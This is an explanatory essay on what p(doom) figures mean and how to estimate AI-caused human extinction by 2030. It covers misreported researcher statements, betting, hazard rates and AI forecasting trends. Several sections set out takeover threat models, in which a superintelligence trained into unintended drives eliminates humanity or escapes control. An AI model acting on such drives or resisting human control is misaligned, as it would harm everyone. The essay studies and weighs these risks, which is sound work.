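# Betting on human extinction from AI by 2030, and why its probability by a date is hard to estimate

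## What does it mean to say that AI may kill everyone by 2030?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone, and some think this could happen within a few years. They often state the risk as a single percentage called p(doom), the probability a person gives that AI will cause a disaster for all humanity. Sceptics regard these numbers as guesses, and some ask the people who state them to bet money on them. The year 2030 comes up often, partly because two public bets and several forecasting studies use it as their deadline.

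On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that AI's own builders think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a second post, also reprinted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement".

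Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. One way to get there is recursive self-improvement, which City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* describes as capable AI systems helping to develop more powerful successors. Those successors then help develop the next generation, and the process may run faster than people can follow. Hubinger fears it will end in a system nobody knows how to align, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align such a system.

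Coxon gave a deadline but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the decade ending in September 2036.

Within days, writers had combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed the combined claim to Coxon in the headline but quoted Hubinger correctly below it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an issue of the newsletter Not-Ship, quoted Hubinger's sentence exactly, then a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". By 21 September the combined claim had reached a national newspaper. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a columnist asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension, under a sub-heading that put the odds of humans existing by 2030 at "almost 90 per cent".

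Other reports made different mistakes. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gave the correct year but attributed the warning to the wrong person. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten-year period but omitted "more than" before "10%". The summary also added "without proper safeguards", a condition that appears in neither of Hubinger's posts. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gave the correct probability but no date.

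Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 removes more than half of the time for the event to happen. Someone who puts 10% on the full ten years might put 8% on the years to 2030, or well under 1%, and we can't tell which from Hubinger's posts. "By 2030" can also mean either before 2030 begins or before it ends, which from September 2026 leaves a little over three years or a little over four.

### Outcome, cause, date and conditions

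A p(doom) figure is a definite claim only if the person giving it says what would happen, what would cause it, by when, and on what assumptions. People who quote these figures tend to fill in any missing details themselves.

Claims about AI risk differ most in the outcome they describe. *Extinction* means that no living humans remain, though some surveys count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves some people alive, for instance under the lasting control of AI systems. A *global catastrophe* kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Most forecasting studies use this last threshold, sometimes with small changes. In the survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the deaths must exceed a tenth of humanity and fall within five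 years. A tenth of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so a global catastrophe could still leave seven billion survivors. A person's probability of sudden extinction therefore cannot be higher than their probability of a global catastrophe, and it may be far lower.

Much of what people said in September 2026 falls between these categories. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if superintelligence arrives without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe and the death of most people is a global catastrophe,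 but neither is extinction. Semafor still reported Christiano's warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

The cause matters because AI could contribute to a disaster in more than one way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) distinguishes between people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. If a terrorist designs a virus with a chatbot's help, it is unclear whether AI or the terrorist killed the victims. Two people with the same fears could give different p(doom)s because they disagree about this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but they still disagreed about which ones counted. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the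 dangers that don't involve AI were substantial on their own.

Estimates often have no date. Shendruk's table of famous p(doom)s ranges from above zero for Sam Altman of OpenAI to more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it has no column for the year. *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)" for most people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone. A commenter replies that most of the discussions they see now concern the next ten years or less.

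Conditions are the assumptions under which the number holds. Christiano's estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence without better alignment, so he could believe it while thinking that nobody will do so before 2040. A dated estimate has to account for every possibility, including that superintelligence comes late or that governments step in. Assumptions can change an estimate a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 1% assuming rapid AI progress and 0.08% assuming slow progress.

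| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | none given | AI "could kill us all" | end of the decade | none stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | none stated |
| Marks, September 2026 | none given | extinction or something similarly bad | "next few years" | none stated |
| Christiano, September 2026 | none given | permanent loss of control; most people could die | none in this statement | superintelligence without better alignment |
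| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated |

### Dario Amodei's 25%

The last row of the table concerns an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* that he had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the "next few decades". It linked this claim to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reports an onstage conversation on 17 September 2025. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

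Amodei named neither an outcome nor a date in those words. Axios supplied the outcome by explaining p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. The decades do not appear in the article. VandeHei may well have been asking about extinction, but Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is middling or merely bad. Unless he was speaking loosely, "really, really badly" has to cover many outcomes besides everyone dying.

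The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* also gives the same 25% a milder meaning, as a chance of job losses and security risks. Amodei was just as unspecific two years earlier, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as seeing a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong".

The Forecasting Research Institute also treated Amodei's 25% as more precise than it was, which is a little surprising because writing exact questions is its job. It compared the 25% with its own experts' 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and remarked that forecasts vary wildly. They do, but part of that gap exists because Amodei gave the chance of things going "really, really badly", with no date, while the experts forecast a specific death toll by a deadline.

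### What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

Even if someone who says 10% has stated all four things, there is no record of past human extinctions to check the estimate against. When a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can collect the days that had this forecast and check whether it rained on about one in ten of them. Shendruk contrasts p(doom) with such forecasts and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation data. For this reason she calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign. She also quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

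Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a measure of how strongly one person believes something, rather than a frequency like that of rainfall. It means that Hubinger finds extinction within ten years at least as likely as drawing the single red ball from an urn of ten. A credence can also be understood as a fair price for a bet. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% should think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, whether or not anything like it has happened before. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out this reading of probability in the 1920s and 1930s, and it limits which credences a person can consistently hold. If you would pay $10 for that ticket and also $95 for one that pays $100 if the event does *not* happen, your two credences are inconsistent, because you would spend $105 to receive $100 for certain.

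A probability can be meaningful even if the event can happen only once. A particular election happens only once too, and researchers score forecasters by checking, across many different questions, whether events they give a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. It is harder to find evidence that a probability of extinction is accurate, because a good record on elections may not carry over to extinction, and a forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

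In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, makes this point against Hubinger by name. Gold accepts that credences can help people to compare and update their beliefs. He objects to publishing them, because the public takes "10%" from a head of alignment science as an expert's measurement, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates at least had earlier outbreaks to study. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the same misunderstanding. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

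Gold wants researchers to warn people in words, without giving a probability. This would keep people from mistaking a guess for a measurement, but it would also hide how much people disagree. Gold writes that AI poses serious risks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both agree with that, yet they would want very different responses.

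### Why critics ask for bets

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) observes that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce forecasts precise enough to turn out false. A bet is an old way to get this precision, because two people cannot agree on stakes until they agree on what counts as the event, when the deadline falls and who will decide the result. The same contract could not have used both Hubinger's date of 2036 and the newspapers' date of 2030.

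A bet also makes being wrong cost money. Suppose two people bet on an AI accident that both would survive, and one thinks it has a 10% chance of happening while the other thinks 1%. A ticket that pays $100 if the accident happens is worth $10 to the first person and $1 to the second. If the second sells it to the first for $5, the buyer expects to gain $5 on average and the seller $4, each by their own estimate. Someone who says 10% in public but will not pay even $2 for the ticket may really believe the chance is lower, though people also turn down bets for other reasons, such as a dislike of gambling or a shortage of cash.

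Suspicion of this kind was common in September 2026. Critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour them. Coxon's answer, given to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), was that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence about the size or timing of the risk, because a person might reasonably leave such a job over either a 2% or a 50% chance of killing everyone. A bet with stated odds and a deadline would be more informative.

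Extinction, though, is awkward to bet on. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread points out that correct predictions about sports and markets are easy to profit from, so bold ones are soon tested. The incentives are reversed for predictions of extinction, because the people who think everyone else underestimates the danger don't expect to be alive if they are right, and they are asking for resources now. A pessimist who won an ordinary bet on extinction could neither collect nor use the winnings, so the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that humanity would survive to 2030, paid his opponent at the start.

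## How does a long-run estimate of extinction differ from an estimate with a deadline?

Three years before Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of "more than 10% within the next decade", he commented that he tended to put p(doom) at around 80%. His comment was on Greg Colbourn's *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He may have grown more hopeful in those three years, and "doom" may cover more than the death of every human. But he could also have held both views at once, because the 80% has no deadline. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but expects the disaster to take longer than ten years, can give both numbers. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the post, asked Hubinger for his median time until human extinction, the point by which he thought extinction as likely as not.

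### An end point without a date

The best-known case for a high long-run estimate is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *Book Review*, insists that they mean this literally, and he agrees with the claim if the word "probably" is added.

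*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the probability of extinction close to 100%, on the condition that superintelligence is built. The book gives some reasons to expect superintelligence, but as an article in Lawfare observes, it focuses mainly on what would happen if engineers succeeded in building it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the predicted loss of control as the "default outcome", meaning that it will happen unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

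Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust hundreds of billions of numbers, a little at a time, until a language model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals off those numbers afterwards. The model picks up whatever drives worked in training, and these may differ from the ones its makers wanted. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. A superintelligence with equally odd drives would probably have a better use for the Earth's matter and energy than keeping humans alive. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival, and it would win a fight against humanity. Engineers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so their methods must work the first time they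 try them on one strong enough to do so.

None of this establishes what drives the system will have, or how or when it will kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Quirk quotes their two examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. You almost certainly won't win tomorrow's lottery, though nobody knows which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky made the same point in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, using the example of a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive.

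The airport example supports only one part of the argument, the claim that a superintelligence would get its way. You can predict your friend's arrival because you know where your friend wants to go, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will know what a superintelligence wants. To conclude that it would cause extinction, they also need nearly all the drives that training might produce to lead to a world without people. Quirk stops agreeing at roughly this point. Quirk accepts that AI will greatly surpass humans and could defeat them, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. Quirk also complains that the comparison with physics suggests a certainty close to that of a natural law.

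The book gives the ice cube ten minutes to melt, an easy estimate because people have watched a lot of ice melt. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to give a time for superintelligence, writing that they don't know "whether we have ten years left". On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that forecasters have repeatedly moved their dates for general AI by years at a time.

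Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no way for humanity to survive without a global ban on developing more powerful AI. In *Book Review*, Mowshowitz warns readers not to turn this into a claim that everyone will be dead by, say, 2029 if there is no ban. On his reading, they see a risk that keeps growing for as long as companies keep trying to build more powerful AI, and nobody knows how long the companies would take to succeed or whether they will. A reader could accept every argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and still think extinction by 2030 unlikely.

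Without a date, the thesis is very hard to prove wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, gave their reply to the book the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Any number of years without superintelligence would count neither for nor against the thesis, and the experiment that would settle it is building superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want to forbid.

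### Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom)

Yudkowsky would like people to stop swapping p(doom)s, though others attribute a figure of more than 95% to him. He dislikes dates even more. In a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints, he says he spent two decades yelling at people nearby to stop swapping "insane made-up 'AI timelines' at parties", and that they then invented p(doom) and swapped that instead. He has avoided naming years himself, partly because he fears that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. In 2017 he did accept one date, 2030, when he took the other side of Bryan Caplan's bet.

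He has several complaints about p(doom). It combines futures in which people act very differently into a single number, but people need to know the chance of doom given a particular course of action. People with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen. Most people have never trained in calibration (matching their probabilities to how often things happen), so they can't express the number meaningfully. He thinks that forcing a rough intuition into a number may even damage the intuition, and he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom), saying that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

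Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. His own answer, with Soares, is an international treaty under which inspectors would monitor all the computing power capable of training or running more powerful AI. They suggest eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 as a safe threshold, so a person who kept nine in a garage without monitoring would be breaking the law. They would also ban the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques.

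The question reveals more than a percentage would, but commenters under the same post found it just as unclear as p(doom). One asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty is very different from a rule made by American regulators. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero. A third compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

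Someone there also defended using numbers, pointing out that they let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. The post itself recommends asking for two probabilities: the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques, and the chance of doom all things considered. Even this may not prevent confusion. One commenter objected that companies will have moved on from present techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk. The same commenter expected people to quote that number as a forecast of what will happen.

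I find the most persuasive reply to be that plans need dates.

One commenter argues that timelines matter more directly to decisions than the probability of an AI takeover does. An eight-year safety project is well worth starting if superintelligence is fifteen years away, but nearly useless if it is four years away. This objection applies only partly to Yudkowsky and Soares, because if they are right about the outcome, a ban would be the right policy in any year. According to the If Anyone Builds It site, people must act "from a position of uncertainty, or we won't act at all". Quirk agrees that it hardly matters whether the danger is 10% or 90% if the only question is whether to build superintelligence.

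Most other decisions do depend on the date, including how quickly to negotiate the ban. Planners can manage without a single predicted year if they have a range of years with a probability for each. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher's list of common errors includes discarding a forecast's error bars and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

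### Building an estimate with a deadline

To get from the book's thesis to an estimate for the end of 2030, start with the chance that superintelligence arrives by then. Multiply it by the chance that superintelligence causes extinction, given that it arrives by then. Multiply again by the chance that extinction, if it comes, comes before the deadline, because an AI might need years to build the factories it requires before it could do without people. The result has to come down if governments or companies might stop the work first. In symbols:

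dated estimate = *a* × (1 − *s*) × *d* × *t*

Here *a* is the chance that superintelligence would arrive by the deadline if nobody stopped the work, *s* is the chance that somebody stops it first, *d* is the chance of extinction given arrival, and *t* is the chance that extinction comes by the deadline. Suppose *a* is 60% and *s* is one in six. The chance of arrival by the deadline is then 60% × 5/6, or 50%. If *d* is 90% and *t* is 80%, the dated estimate is 50% × 90% × 80%, or 36%.

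Two of the numbers in this formula are easy to get wrong. Many forecasts of arrival already allow for a possible ban, so an estimate that starts from one of these should leave out *s* to avoid counting the ban twice. The value of *d* should be the danger if superintelligence arrives early. Someone might put the danger at 30% in general but at 60% if superintelligence arrives by 2030, because researchers would have had less time to prepare. Using 30% would then halve the answer.

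Forecasts of arrival are also often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander treats the gap between AGI and superintelligence as a separate quantity. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the gap, while a shortage of computing power or of training data from beyond the human level could lengthen it. A forecaster who uses the date of AGI in the formula therefore has to allow for this gap.

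The chance of a halt depends partly on whether governments have prepared for one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a halt, which is a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, from the "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional systems that would make a halt possible. Governments could build the off switch while still disagreeing about whether to use it. A halt, which might have to last for decades, would lower the dated estimate but leave *d* unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still hope that humanity survives. Quirk draws a parallel with people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades, and thinks they were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's ability to choose to survive.

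The formula covers only one route to extinction. It would need a separate term for people misusing a much weaker AI, and if the bet counts extinction from any cause, it would also need terms for dangers unrelated to AI.

A single value of *t* is also rather crude. A superintelligence that arrives in early 2027 has almost four years to kill everyone before the deadline, and one that arrives in December 2030 has a few weeks. A better version works out the product for each possible year of arrival and adds up the results:

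dated estimate = sum over years *y* of *a*(*y*) × *d*(*y*) × *t*(*y*)

Now *a*(*y*) is the chance that superintelligence arrives in year *y*, after accounting for any chance of a stop. The table below uses invented numbers, with the 50% chance of arrival spread evenly over four years and the danger constant at 90%.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival that year | Extinction given arrival | Chance it comes by the end of 2030 | Contribution |
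|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12.5% | 90% | 95% | 10.7% |
| 2028 | 12.5% | 90% | 90% | 10.1% |
| 2029 | 12.5% | 90% | 80% | 9.0% |
| 2030 | 12.5% | 90% | 55% | 6.2% |
| Total | 50% | | | 36% |

The total is the same 36% as before, because the numbers in the fourth column average 80%. If arrival is more likely in the later years, with a 5% chance in each of 2027 and 2028, 10% in 2029 and 30% in 2030, the chance of arrival by the deadline is still 50%, but the estimate of extinction by the deadline falls to about 30%.

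### Hazard rates

A hazard rate also describes risk over time. It is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a chance of about 4% over four years and 63% over a century. The same yearly risk can therefore produce a small estimate for a near deadline and a very large one when no deadline is set.

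Hubinger's number fits very different estimates for 2030 because the hazard, or the risk per year, can change over time. If the number is exactly 10% over the ten years from September 2026, a constant hazard would be a little over 1% a year, and the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. If the hazard doubles every year, that chance is only about 0.2%, and nearly all the danger falls after 2030. The hazard could also peak early, perhaps because the first superintelligences are the dangerous ones and people who survive them learn to control the rest. Most of the 10% might then fall before 2031. Mowshowitz reads Yudkowsky and Soares as describing a risk that grows for as long as companies keep trying, which corresponds to a rising hazard.

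### Same danger, different dates

Three imaginary people, A, B and C, all think that if extinction comes, there is an 80% chance it will come before the deadline. Their estimates already allow for governments or companies stopping work on AI.

| Person | Superintelligence by the end of 2030 | Extinction given arrival | Extinction in time, if it comes | Extinction by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
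| A | 50% | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| B | 5% | 90% | 80% | 3.6% |
| C | 45% | 10% | 80% | 3.6% |

A and B could both agree with the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If both expect superintelligence to arrive eventually and to be just as dangerous when it does, they will give the same undated p(doom) of about 90%, but A's estimate for 2030 is ten times B's. B and C give the same estimate for 2030 for different reasons. B thinks superintelligence is distant and deadly, while C thinks it may well be close and is probably survivable.

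New evidence would reveal their disagreement. If everyone became certain that superintelligence would arrive before the deadline, and nothing else changed, B's estimate would jump from 3.6% to 72%, while C's would rise to 8%. If researchers instead found an alignment method that persuaded both B and C that the danger given arrival was only 1%, B's estimate would drop to 0.04% and C's to 0.36%, which is nine times B's.

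Yudkowsky complains that one number can hide very different models, and he is right about B and C. This is a good reason to ask people for the parts of their estimate as well as the total. A bet on extinction by 2030 could reveal the disagreement between A and B, but not the one between B and C, because they would accept the same odds.

### Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo

Two people have published enough of their reasoning to fill in most of the formula. In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn wrote that AGI was "0-5 years away" and that the chance of doom given AGI was about 90%. He based the date on the growth of effective training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimated this at 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 in 2022 and projected that it would grow about tenfold a year, to 10²⁸ in 2025 and 10³¹ in 2028. He thought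 AGI was probably somewhere in that range.

To support the 90%, he listed four unsolved problems: giving an AI the right goal in training, getting it to adopt that goal, preventing people from misusing it, and managing a world with many such systems. Failure at any one could be fatal, so he wanted watertight solutions to all four. He attributed nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. That leaves almost no chance that engineers solve the problems in time, which is a very strong claim to base on a list of problems nobody has solved yet.

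Colbourn gave no date for extinction, so Grilo worked one out in the comments. He assumed that "0-5 years away" meant a 75% chance of AGI within five years, spread evenly. Multiplying this by the 90% chance of doom given AGI gives a 67.5% chance of doom within five years, or 13.5 percentage points a year. At that rate the total reaches 50% after 3.70 years. This is a simple version of the sum over arrival dates that assumes extinction immediately follows AGI.

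The 75% was Grilo's guess, which he added after a reader objected that "0-5 years away" does not imply certainty and could mean any probability from 51% to 100%. The median time to doom is 2.8 years at 100%, but more than five years at 51%, because the chance of doom within five years is then only 46%. Colbourn agreed to bet on Grilo's terms without offering a median of his own.

The deadline implied by a phrase like "0-5 years away" also moves when people repeat the phrase later. In October 2023 it meant by October 2028. Grilo quoted it again in June 2024 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which announced a bet running to the end of 2027. A reader who took the phrase as current would have put the deadline eight months later, in June 2029. Colbourn has since accepted a fixed date of 1 January 2030 in a bet with Caplan, who described it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*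 (2026).

Grilo estimates the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He starts from the fact that mammal species usually last about a million years, which suggests a risk of one in a million a year, and then divides by ten because humans currently have tight control of AI development. Colbourn replied that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, and that a better precedent is *Homo sapiens* wiping out the other, less intelligent hominids. Colbourn has a point, because how long mammal species usually last is weak evidence about a species that is trying to build something more intelligent than itself.

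Grilo also splits his estimate into parts. He gives a 0.1% chance that the world economy grows by at least 30% in a single year by 2027, his sign of transformative AI, and a 0.01% chance of extinction given that growth. The product is one in ten million. But he introduces these as the guesses he would make "to be consistent with" his overall figure, so they aren't independent support for it. They also don't quite match it, because the product covers the whole period to 2027 while the overall figure is for one year.

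The parts still show where the two men disagree, though the comparison is rough because explosive growth and AGI are different events. For arrival, the 75% that Grilo assumed for Colbourn is 750 times Grilo's own 0.1%. For extinction given arrival, Colbourn's 90% is 9,000 times Grilo's 0.01%. If Grilo raised his probability of arrival to 75% but kept his 0.01%, he would still put the chance of extinction at less than one in ten thousand.

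## Why are the parts of a 2030 estimate so uncertain?

Grilo and Colbourn disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, and even more about whether it will kill everyone. New evidence can settle the disagreement about timing much sooner. AI companies release new models several times a year, so anyone can compare last year's forecasts with what the models now do. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so forecasts of how dangerous it would be, or how quickly it would act, have not been tested this way.

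### Arrival

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. What they said would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

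Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was by over 1,000 AI researchers, who in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

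Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Other forecasts were too fast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were later. Two of them found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

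A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve on maths tests could still be right that superintelligence is decades away, if something the tests don't measure slows its development. But when forecasters were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress, which is a reason to be more suspicious of late dates than of early ones.

People most often extrapolate a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, largely in software, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The original trend was a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026), and the best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling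 time was about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

Those two rates lead to very different horizons by 2030. Starting from 27 hours at the end of November 2026, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach about 3,500 hours by the end of 2030, which is less than two years of full-time work. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 170 years of full-time work.

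The doubling time seems fairly solid. The blog post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that amounts to only a little over four months of progress.

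It is much less clear what a long horizon means. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, they would be only about a year and a half behind the estimates. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations, so the lag may be getting longer.

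Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Judgement is even harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

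To turn the trend into a date, forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which horizon would let a company replace its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had cut his own requirement from three years to one, partly because a new Claude model impressed him. That change was one reason his median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

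Experts as a group give much later dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year, under the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' 25% by 2039 falls to about 20%.

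The same experts predicted that AI's time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase the experts expected over eight months had been reported in under three weeks.

### Two years earlier or later

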